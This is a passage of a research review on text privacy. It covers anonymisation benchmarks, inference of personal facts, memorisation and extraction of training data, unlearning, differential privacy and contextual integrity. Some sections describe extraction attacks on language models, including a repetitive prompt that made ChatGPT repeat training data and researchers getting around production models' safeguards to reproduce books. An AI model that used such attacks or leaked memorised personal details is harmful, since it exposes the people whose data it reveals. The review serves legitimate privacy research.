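N is the number of people in the document, Oᵢ is the number of facts the original reveals about person i, and Aᵢ is the attacker's total score for that person on the masked version. Both rates run from 0 (everything exposed) to 1 (everything protected).

In the researchers' example, a document reveals four facts about one person, two about a second and three about a third. The attacker scores 2 on the first person and 1.5 on the second, and misses the third. It has recovered 3.5 facts out of 9, so the collective rate is 1 − 3.5/9, or 0.611. The three people's own rates are 0.50, 0.25 and 1.00, which average to an individual rate of 0.583. The individual rate is lower because it weights each person equally, so the second person's low rate counts as much as the others' even though the document reveals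 only two facts about that person.

The researchers compared four ways of hiding information. Longformer is a conventional detector that marks listed types of text. DeID-GPT prompts a language model to redact such types. DP-Prompt has a model paraphrase the text with high randomness to disguise the writing style. Adversarial anonymisation repeatedly rewrites the text to block the guesses a model makes about one chosen person. The last three ran on six language models, so the table gives ranges.

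| Method | Posts: mentions masked | Posts: collective protection | Judgments: mentions masked | Judgments: collective protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 88% | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| DeID-GPT | 92–98% | 68–84% | 89–99% | 40–67% |
| DP-Prompt | 21–72% | 13–48% | 29–90% | 13–68% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 89–98% | 76–87% | 55–89% | 31–51% |

The individual rates were all within about four percentage points of the collective ones. On the judgments, Longformer masked 94 percent of the identifying mentions and completely hid 99.7 percent of direct identifiers such as names, but the attacker could still recover two thirds of the facts.

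Even an unmasked judgment would score roughly 12 percent for protection, because the attacker makes mistakes. On the original judgments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found about 97 percent of the people and got about 91 percent of their facts right. By that estimate, Longformer's masking improved protection by only about 21 points, and several versions of DP-Prompt, which scored 13 or 14 percent, barely improved it.

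Most of the masking methods completely protected facts with fixed formats in the posts, such as phone numbers, email addresses and ID numbers. The judgments contain no such facts, and their length gives the attacker more context. A detector may remove "lawyer" but leave "representing the applicant", which reveals the person's occupation and, since lawyers need a degree, their education.

That example also suggests that the 33 percent may overstate the harm to privacy. About 40 percent of the facts in the judgments concern someone's occupation, position, affiliation or education. Some of these facts describe judges, lawyers and government agents, who appear in these public documents because of their jobs. Correctly inferring a judge's occupation counts as a success for the attacker but doesn't invade the judge's privacy.

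Oh and colleagues also found that people other than the main subject could be less protected. When adversarial anonymisation ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and targeted the applicant in each judgment, it protected 47.2 percent of the facts about the applicant but only 36.2 percent of the facts about everyone, including the applicant. The rate for the other people alone must therefore have been even lower. Five of the six language models showed a gap in this direction. DeID-GPT, which doesn't target a particular person, protected 67.4 percent of all facts when it ran on GPT-4.1, compared with 35.9 percent for adversarial anonymisation on the same model.

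Longformer doesn't concentrate on one person, yet it also protected applicants slightly better than people in general (38.4 against 33.0 percent), so such concentration is probably not the whole explanation. Another reason may be that the roles of lawyers and judges are so easy to infer. In the online posts, adversarial anonymisation protected people in general 6 to 9 points better than it protected the author. Those posts describe other people through their connection to the author, so changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides Lisa as well.

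### Is an inference a privacy violation?

Staab and colleagues describe these inferences as privacy violations. The argument for this has four premises: the fact is sensitive, the person didn't disclose it, the deduction is reliable, and someone can act on it. All four seem to hold when an insurer works out from a customer's posts that she has a serious illness, but often at least one fails for the facts in the benchmarks.

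Deciding whether someone has disclosed a fact is harder than it looks. In 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. Samaritans didn't ask the monitored people for permission or tell them they were being monitored. The charity argued that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public, but many people objected, and nine days after the launch it took the app offline permanently.

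Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can waive a right only intentionally. They disagree with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people can give up their right to privacy over something by leaving it in view, even by accident. Rumbold and Wilson imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research without realising that it reveals a rare disorder. A geneticist works this out and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so they conclude that the geneticist violated her right to privacy.

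Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts. The participants did only a little better than chance. It is hard to claim that people knowingly disclosed a fact if they can't tell that their words reveal it.

The obvious objection is that readers have always drawn inferences. Rumbold and Wilson consider Sherlock Holmes deducing Annabel's illness from her conversation at a party, and someone realising over a family meal that their sister has lost her job. They accept that deliberately working out what you know someone wants to hide infringes that person's rights. If you can't help noticing, they say, you have no duty to avoid knowing, though you may still have a duty not to tell others. Their position is consistent, but it implies that a good deal of ordinary curiosity is wrong.

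Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, takes the opposite view, that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it. If Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, Tom may conclude that Smith's kidneys have failed, even if Smith didn't know that this followed and didn't want Tom to know. Mainz extends this to computers, so a data scientist whose neighbour boasts about his pickup truck may use a model to predict that the neighbour votes Republican. Mainz argues that if every step was legitimate, the result must be too.

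Mainz's principle seems right about Tom, but it permits less than it first appears to. It doesn't cover inferences from illegitimately obtained information, and Mainz is willing to concede that much of the data companies use may have been obtained that way. Mainz also suggests that obtaining information by deception would make it illegitimate, which would rule out Staab and colleagues' deceptive chatbot. And the principle covers only drawing a conclusion, whereas the geneticist in Annabel's case also told the newspapers, which is much of what seems wrong in that case.

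The principle also doesn't account for scale. A curious neighbour can study a few people, but at 4 cents a profile, a company or a stalker could study a whole town. Cheap inference removes the protection people had when profiling them took too much work, even though it doesn't make any single deduction worse.

Some inferences are too general to count as learning anything private. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), ten privacy researchers give the example of Mr S, a smoker. Studies of other people have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The researchers argue that this is science, not an attack on his privacy. Similarly, *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* uses the term "non-attack" for guessing that each resident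 of a US census block belongs to the block's majority race or ethnic group, even though it reports that such guesses are right about 75 percent of the time.

These examples show that publishing a general pattern doesn't violate the privacy of everyone who fits it. They are less useful for judging a profiler that reads someone's posts. Publishing the fact that Melbourne has hook turns is harmless, but a profiler combines that fact with a particular person's comment to infer where that person lives. Whether this is objectionable depends on how the profiler got the comment and what it does with the answer.

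The objection about trivial facts applies strongly to SPIA. Sex and nationality make up 1,919 of its 7,040 facts, or 27 percent, and both rates give them the same weight as a passport number. In Text A, the courier can guess from Nora Lindqvist's name that she is a woman, and SPIA would count that as a fact to protect. SPIA also undercounts sensitive facts, because it has no category for health, religion or sexual orientation and so would miss the chemotherapy in Text B. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the equal weighting and recommend a separate analysis by sensitivity. Until someone does one, the 33 percent figure is better evidence that masking leaves many facts recoverable than of how much privacy people lose.

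Certainty ratings address a different objection, that many inferences are mere guesses. SPIA's annotators rated the certainty of each fact from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored only facts rated at least 3, which kept 6,033 of the 7,040. A rating of 1 or 2 means the answer relies mainly on assumptions or bias, such as guessing someone's sex from a first name that both men and women use. The cut-off isn't very strict, because a rating of 3 covers inferences such as Swedish nationality for a lawyer who practises in Stockholm. It also doesn't account for sensitivity, since a hint of illness may be uncertain but very sensitive.

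Leaving out weak guesses makes the benchmark more reliable, but those guesses can still harm people. If an attacker wrongly infers that someone is divorced, SPIA scores that person's marital status as fully protected, even though the attacker may act on the mistake. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief violates someone's privacy, and perhaps it doesn't, but it can injure them. For example, the harbour pilot in Text B may not have cancer, because doctors also use some chemotherapy drugs to treat autoimmune diseases. An employer who assumes she has cancer could dismiss her.

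## Memorisation: what a model repeats after its training data were filtered

An employer has to obtain the message in Text B before inferring anything from it about the harbour pilot. A language model trained on the message might repeat it to people who never received it. Developers filter training data largely to prevent this, but a filter removes only what its detector marks, and the model can learn from everything else.

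### Extraction, near copies and membership

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text. The model learns only general patterns from most of this text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call it "memorization" when a model assigns an unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, and "extraction" when someone prompts the model to write that sequence.

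The usual test for verbatim extraction, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out formally, starts with 100 tokens of known training text. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50, called the suffix. Because models often choose tokens partly at random, researchers can also calculate the probability of the exact suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

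P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

The model writes the whole suffix about 61 percent of the time if every token has a probability of 99 percent, but only about 0.5 percent of the time if every token has a probability of 90 percent.

An exact test misses a continuation that differs by one comma, so researchers also look for approximate memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two common measures. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and BLEU scores how many short word sequences they share. These measures are a rough guide to privacy. A phone number with one wrong digit scores as a near copy but is useless to a caller. A loose paraphrase of Text B scores as dissimilar, although it reveals the same information to the employer.

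Membership inference means trying to work out whether a text was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model assigns it a suspiciously high probability. How much this reveals depends on the training set. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model trained on notes about cancer patients, where learning that someone appears in the data reveals that they had cancer. If the training set is a large part of the public web, learning that it included a certain page usually reveals much less.

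### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can also write a training sequence that it never memorised, because the sequence was easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on passages from Wikipedia. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the suffixes in its training data and 1.8 percent of comparable suffixes outside it, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions were false positives.

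Some extraction methods are even less reliable. Cooper and colleagues tried one that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 13B produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended, so the model could not have memorised it.

Short sequences are a particular problem for privacy research because most identifiers are only a few tokens long. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined this with email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They gave the multilingual model mGPT3-13B the 100 tokens that preceded each one in its training data. The model completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers.

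Clues in the prompt explain most of these successes. When a model produced the correct email address, the prompt had already revealed 90 percent of it on average, by the researchers' measure of overlap, compared with 50 percent when the model failed. Among prompts that revealed less than half of the address, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers gave the models people's names and asked for their contact details, the models produced the right email address in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Eight methods of membership inference did little better than chance.

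These results are good evidence that earlier studies overstated memorisation, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and bigger models may retain more. Whether a model memorised an email address or guessed it also matters less to the address's owner, who will get the unwanted email even if the model correctly guessed firstname.lastname@ followed by their employer's domain.

A failed extraction doesn't prove that the model retained nothing. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, the probability threshold for evidence of memorisation was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for some of them. A passage just above that threshold would count as memorised, although nobody could run the model often enough to see it produce the passage.

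### Production models

Early demonstrations of memorisation used much weaker models than today's. In 2021, researchers extracted people's names and addresses from GPT-2, and in 2023 another team used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, including personal details. Companies have since trained their models to refuse such requests and added output filters.

Safeguards on commercial models do not always prevent them from reproducing training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 percent, Grok 3 70.3 percent and GPT-4.1 4.0 percent. Gemini and Grok complied with plain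 requests, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered no more than 10 percent of the text.

More recent models also memorise. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, OpenAI withdrew the coding test SWE-Bench Verified in 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word.

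These results show that commercial models can memorise long passages of training text and that safeguards don't always stop the models from reproducing them. They are weak evidence about how often such models reveal rare personal details, because a famous novel or popular benchmark appears on the web many times, while a private person's phone number may appear only once.

### Repetition and model size

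Lukas and colleagues directly measured how repetition in the training data affects leakage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court judgments, company emails and reviews of health care providers, then searched about four million tokens of the models' output for personal details from the training data. A detail that appeared twice as often in training leaked about twice as often. Leakage also increased with model size. On the judgments, the smallest model revealed 9 percent of the names, and a model six times larger revealed 23 percent.

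Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between repetition and memorisation. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input but never in the desired output. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. They suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

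Their figures also show that memory is hard to separate from guesswork. They gave each model the text before a name plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning, when it had never seen these private records, and 91 times afterwards. But the correct completions covered only 15 different names both times, and without the first letter the model got only one name right both times. The larger Llama 3.1 8B was right 83 times before fine-tuning and 48 times after. Bigger models therefore seem to reveal more names partly because they are better at guessing common ones.

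### What filtering leaves in

The simplest gap left by filtering the training data is a span that the detector misses. Lukas and colleagues cite a modern detector that finds 97 percent of names in clinical notes but only 80 percent of care unit numbers. A story that points to one person, such as Text B, is a harder problem, because masking would leave most of it for the model to repeat.

The third gap arises when a model combines facts from separate documents. A local newspaper might name the island's harbour pilot, while an anonymous forum post describes her treatment. A filter that checks one document at a time can't detect that the forum post makes the newspaper article sensitive. Models can probably make such connections from memory, since some models in Wen and Li's test named interviewees without searching the web.

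Audits of public datasets show how much personal information gets past filters. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web that its curators released for research in 2023. The curators tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues searched a random sample of one in a thousand items (12.8 million) for likely personal details, using Presidio and keyword searches, and checked the results by hand.

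They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. They also found 168 CVs and cover letters that they could match to real people online, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole collection. Some of the 168 listed the writer's disability or religion, contact details for references, or the birth dates of the writer's children.

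By one estimate, the face blurring missed at least 100 million faces. The curators had measured the face detector's recall at about 91 percent, but missing one face in eleven adds up in a collection this large.

Nobody had run a text filter on CommonPool, so the audit didn't test one, but it does suggest what a filter on the captions would have missed. Presidio flagged addresses in about 370,000 captions and in the text of about 1.4 million images. Many of those flags were false alarms, though some of the CVs showed home addresses. The metadata of image files also sometimes gave a full name or an exact location.

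Finding a passport number in a training set doesn't show that any model memorised it, but duplicates make personal data harder to remove. Twenty of the 168 CVs and letters appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting the original may leave another copy for the next scraper. Passwords are often duplicated too. *Position* cites a security company's finding that a 2024 archive from Common Crawl, a common source of training text, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63 percent of them on more than one page.

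### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that the risk to one person also depends on whose data is in the training set alongside theirs. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken at random from the web and checked its output for the addresses.

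Adding addresses to the training data made those already there easier to extract. The model revealed 57 addresses when half of them were in its training data and 283 when all of them were. Extraction from the first tenth, which had been in the data from the start, rose more than sevenfold.

When the researchers deleted every address that the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, the new model revealed other addresses. They repeated this until the fourth retrained model revealed no addresses in response to the same prompts. Retraining after deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect.

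The newly exposed addresses were probably already close to being extractable, since the first model assigned them a fairly high probability. Borkar and colleagues compare the effect to peeling an onion, where removing one layer exposes the next.

In the same experiments, later training could also make the model repeat addresses it had seen earlier but had not repeated at the time. This accounted for up to a third of the memorisation observed. The main trigger seemed to be overlapping text, such as another address with the same first name. Removing such text from the later training data prevented the model from repeating all but 10 of the 177 affected addresses.

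Filtering reduces the total risk, because models trained on data with fewer addresses output far fewer of them. But people whose addresses the filter misses may be less safe than they were before it removed everyone else's. An audit of a finished model can't establish the remaining risk if the developer, or someone who downloads the model, later trains it further. The experiments covered only email addresses and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in a large commercial model is uncertain.

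### Unlearning identifiers

Retraining a large model after every deletion request would be very expensive. Unlearning methods instead try to remove particular information from a trained model. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) tested one such method on small BERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 928 hospital discharge summaries.

One version of each model trained on summaries that included identifiers, and another trained on summaries in which an X replaced every direct identifier, such as a name. The second version still learned to predict quasi-identifiers ("indirect identifiers" in the paper), and it predicted more of them as training continued. Pseudonymising the records reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as one would expect if much of what identifies a patient is in the rest of the summary.

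SANI first resets half of the neurons in a model's last layer to disrupt its memory of fine details. It then retrains the model on the same records, but never to predict a word on a list of identifiers. After 13 more passes through the data, a fifth as much training as the original run, the models predicted almost none of the listed identifiers, direct or indirect, and BERT was as good as before at predicting other words.

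These scores count any prediction of a listed term, even in the wrong place, so they measure both how readily a model uses such terms and what it memorised about patients. In another test, Boutet and Magnana used SANI to remove 380 words from a standard BERT model, including the names of people, places and organisations. The number of times the model produced these words fell from 470,000 to 60,000 after one pass, but it rose slightly for very rare words. That rise is troubling because an unusual surname or village name can single someone out.

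The method also needs a complete list of what to forget. For the medical records, people had already marked the identifiers. A hospital without such annotations would have to use a detector, and SANI would not target any identifiers the detector missed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy needs no list. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M a training procedure that involves some randomness, and O any set of models that might result. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and O:

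Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose O contains every model that would reveal the pilot's chemotherapy when asked, and that training without Text B has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding Text B raises that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,981 in a million, or 0.3 percent, which is much weaker protection.

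Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on the model's weights at every training step and adding random noise. The noise hides the effect of any single record, but it also makes the model less accurate.

Differential privacy covers a rare job or an illness as well as a phone number, and its guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows. If Text B appears in one training record, the guarantee applies to all of it. A filter can't offer this kind of guarantee because it protects only the details it detects.

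Lukas and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2-Large, fine-tuned on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with ε set to 8. They scrubbed the data (removed personal details) with two detectors, including Presidio. In the table, extraction means finding names without knowing anything about the training data, and restoring a name means filling in a masked name in a training sentence.

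| Measure | No protection | Scrubbing | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of names extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Masked names restored | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Correct name chosen from 100 | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Scrubbing protected names better than differential privacy did, but it was worse at hiding whether a sentence was in the training data. The second result makes sense because a scrubbed sentence keeps most of its words, and the model can memorise those.

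However, the zeros for scrubbing are implausibly low. Lukas and colleagues used the same detectors to scrub the data and to find leaks, so a name that the detectors missed both times wouldn't be counted. They acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound.

Both methods raised the model's perplexity, meaning that it predicted new text less well. Some of that loss may be harmless. When the researchers masked the personal details that the unprotected model generated, its perplexity rose from 9 to 14, the same as with differential privacy. In Szep and colleagues' hospital experiment, differential privacy cut one measure of leakage by more than 60 percent, more than any other method they tried, but training was unstable and results varied a good deal between runs.

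### Secrets that several people tell

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that neither filtering nor differential privacy matches what people mean by privacy. They object that differential privacy limits the influence of each individual record, although the same secret can appear in several records. If five colleagues of the harbour pilot each mention her chemotherapy in an email, removing any one email leaves four others, so a model can satisfy the definition and still learn about her illness.

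The protection weakens quickly as more records contain the same secret. If k records contain it and δ is zero, the limit on their combined effect is e^(kε) rather than e^ε. With an ε of 1, one email can multiply the probability of a leak by at most 2.7, while five emails with the same secret can multiply it by at most 148. A developer could treat all five emails as one record, but would first have to know that they share a secret. Lukas and colleagues point out that the size of such groups is often unknown and that protecting large groups makes the model much less useful.

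Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a text, who may not be the person it is about. They add that protecting the contributor is often a reasonable way to protect the subject too, because sensitive facts tend not to circulate widely. Their results give this some support, since names that appeared only once sometimes leaked from the unprotected models but never from the differentially private ones. The distinction matters most for gossip, family news and office email, where several people discuss someone who wrote none of the messages.

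Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This category is much narrower than text that anyone can download, as the passports in CommonPool show. Training only on such text would exclude much of what developers currently use.

Few developers have tried to protect all of a language model's training data with differential privacy. Google did so for VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters, which it trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that the more common practice of applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the much larger original training set unprotected. The model shows that full protection is feasible at a small scale, but Llama 3.1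 70B has 70 times as many parameters, and the leading commercial models are far more capable than either.

### Does memorisation get too much attention?

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* argues that researchers have concentrated on the wrong problem. It surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and classified 48.4 percent as work on training-data leakage. Another 43.6 percent dealt with direct leaks of people's chats, mostly through work on private or decentralised computing. Less than 8 percent covered anything else, including attribute inference and AI agents that pass on private information.

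The paper calls the verbatim repetition of pre-training data "overrated" as a threat. Developers pre-train on huge, varied datasets, usually for only a few passes, so a model is unlikely to memorise a detail that appears once or twice. The paper considers fine-tuning a real risk because the datasets are smaller and the model trains on each record more often. The evidence fits this distinction fairly well. Luo and colleagues found almost no memorised contact details from pre-training, while Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses that appeared only once in their fine-tuning data.

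*Position* also describes leaks that no training-data filter could have prevented. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Later that year, more than 370,000 conversations with Grok became searchable online after users pressed a share button. Many of those users probably thought they were sharing with only a few people. Leaks like these expose whole conversations without anyone having to extract fragments from a model.

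Researchers who study memorisation can reasonably reply that extraction is unusually easy to measure. They can compare a model's output with its training data and, with a method like Cooper and colleagues', estimate how often that comparison misleads them. This may partly explain why so many papers study memorisation, and the number of papers doesn't by itself show that the effort was wasted.

Their stronger argument concerns models whose weights anyone can download. A company may also be unable to retrieve leaked chats, but it can close the database and stop further leaks. It can't recall downloaded copies of a model, add an output filter to them or control how people train them next. If Borkar and colleagues' findings hold for larger models, that further training could cause a model to output personal details that the developer's own tests failed to extract.

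## Contextual integrity: privacy as the proper flow of information

Re-identification, inference and memorisation are all ways to learn something about a person, but whether someone should learn it is a separate question. If a clinic tells the harbour pilot's doctor that she had chemotherapy in March, nobody has wronged her, even though the doctor learns the same fact that her employer learns from Text B. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains the difference between the two disclosures by where the information comes from, where it goes and on what terms.

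### The five parameters

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from surveillance in public places, which the main theories of privacy handled badly. Under those theories, it is hard to say why a data broker shouldn't record what is in your shopping trolley if other shoppers can see it. Nissenbaum argued that every social setting has norms about what information belongs there and how people may pass it on, and that public surveillance is wrong because it breaks those norms. She developed the theory in a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*.

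In a later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Sharing information is therefore not in itself a loss of privacy. Tenants who show landlords their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings have not traded privacy for something else, because both flows follow the norms of their settings. People who talk of balancing privacy against usefulness usually assume that privacy means stopping the flow of information. Developers of masking tools generally assume the same, since they count every identifier that gets through as a failure.

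In this theory, a context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Each context has typical roles, activities and, most importantly, purposes, such as curing disease. Place alone doesn't define a context, so two friends discussing a divorce in a hospital canteen are still in the context of friendship.

Each context has norms for information, and Nissenbaum describes both norms and flows with five parameters:

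- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** whoever passes the information on.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it.
- **Type of information:** for example, a diagnosis, a salary or a school grade.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, for money or because a law requires it.

A description of an information flow has to state the roles of the subject, sender and recipient. "Dr Khan tells Mr Bell" is not enough to judge the flow, because Mr Bell could be a specialist, an insurer or a neighbour.

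The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter, but many privacy disputes depend on it. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change a condition of being seen in public, because people in a street can normally see who is looking at them but can't see who is watching through a camera. This is her reply to defenders of the cameras, who say that anyone could have seen the people being filmed. Similarly, when a court moves its paper files to the web, the words stay the same, but the files reach people who would never have travelled to the courthouse.

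To apply the theory, an analyst specifies a flow's five parameters and compares the flow with the norms of its context. A flow that breaks a norm is an apparent violation, which the analyst examines in a second step.

### Judging the norm itself

Some new practices are worth having even though they break existing norms, some of which are unjust. Nissenbaum therefore asks whether the existing norm or the new practice better serves the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and the purposes of the context.

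Her main example of the third count is medical confidentiality. Weighing only a patient's interest in keeping an illness from employers against an employer's interest in hiring healthy people could favor either side. But patients who expect their doctor to tell their employer may lie to the doctor or stay away, harming their own health and sometimes other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient. The same purpose can also be a reason to go against the patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

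This step separates contextual integrity from the "notice and choice" approach of most websites, under which almost any practice is acceptable if the company discloses it and the user clicks "agree". In contextual integrity, consent is one of many transmission principles, and it doesn't make every flow proper.

### The two messages, one parameter at a time

The two invented messages had no specified senders. Suppose a shop sends Text A and a receptionist at the pilot's clinic sends Text B.

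| Parameter | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nora Lindqvist, a customer | the harbour pilot, a patient |
| Sender | the shop she ordered from | a receptionist at her clinic |
| Recipient | the courier | her employer |
| Type of information | name, delivery address, phone number | medical treatment and its date |
| Transmission principle | for this delivery only | without her consent |

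Text A follows the ordinary norms of shopping, while Text B breaks one of the oldest norms in medicine. Text B also fails the second step, because patients who feared such messages would have a reason to avoid the clinic.

The next table keeps every word of Text A and changes one parameter in each row.

| What changes | New circumstances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The shop gives the courier a customer's details for a delivery | Proper |
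| Subject | Nora Lindqvist has never dealt with the shop | Improper |
| Sender | A bank clerk copied her details from the bank's records | Improper |
| Recipient | The message goes to a former partner she is hiding from | Improper |
| Type of information | 8 Quay Street is a women's refuge, so the address reveals why she is there | Probably improper |
| Transmission principle | The courier may keep the details and sell them | Improper |

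An identifier detector gives the same output in all six rows: a name, an address and a phone number. The same words can even convey a different type of information, because what an address reveals depends on what is there.

Text B, which was improper, becomes proper if the recipient is the hospital pharmacist who prepares the pilot's next treatment, or if the pilot asked the clinic to tell her employer so that she could take sick leave. The detector's output is again the same. Not every change matters. The message would be just as improper if a nurse had sent it instead of the receptionist.

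### Can an identifier detector judge a flow?

These examples support a general argument against using identifier detection as a test of privacy:

1. Whether a flow is proper depends on all five parameters.
2. An identifier detector reads only the text.
3. The same text can travel in proper and improper flows.
4. Therefore, the detector's output can't settle whether a flow is proper.

The conclusion holds even for a detector that finds identifiers without error. Suppose a share p of the messages with a particular wording are improper. A rule that depends only on the wording must block all of them or none, so its error rate is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. If 30 percent are improper, the best such rule is wrong 30 percent of the time, and better training can't reduce that.

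The five parameters do not all matter in every setting. Nissenbaum allows analysts to leave out those that circumstances fix. In a hospital's records system, for instance, the subject is nearly always a patient and the list of possible recipients is short. Similarly, the Californian police reports that Walia and colleagues studied always go from the police to a prosecutor, and the law states which details to remove. A detector can enforce that rule because legislators have already settled everything except the type of information. At the other extreme, users of a general-purpose chatbot may be writing about anyone for any reason.

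Five parameters may also be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add how the recipient uses the information as a sixth. She now thinks this may be necessary, because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, though a sixth parameter would make a detector's task even harder.

A detector can infer some context from the text. "Deliver to" suggests a courier, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter tries to distinguish private persons from public figures, which is a judgement about the subject's role. A stronger model could infer much more from a long email. But the wording of a message often doesn't reveal who will receive it next or what they have promised to do with it, and anyone can forward it unchanged. Developers can supply those facts separately, though that makes a different kind of filter with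 its own drawbacks.

The best defence of detectors is that they were only meant to supply one input to a privacy decision. The type of information is one of the five parameters, and a detector identifies part of it quickly and with little compute. A system that also has the recipient and the purpose can use that output. This defence is right, but it doesn't refute the argument against detectors, which is only against treating their output as the final decision.

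For some types of information, detecting it in a message is nearly enough to show that the message is improper. There are few good reasons to put a working password into a prompt for an outside company's model. If 98 percent of such messages are improper, a filter that blocks them all is wrong 2 percent of the time, perhaps when an administrator is setting up a new account. Security codes from payment cards are probably similar. Detecting a name, address or date shows much less, because people routinely share them for proper reasons.

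Adding types to the list doesn't solve the problem. A detector with a label for medical treatment would catch the chemotherapy in Text B, but it would also catch it in the message to the pharmacist, so it would obstruct proper flows while preventing some improper ones.

### From judging stories to handling email

Language models might be able to judge flows where detectors can't, because they can use a description of the whole situation. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first by asking models for judgments and later by giving them tasks to carry out.

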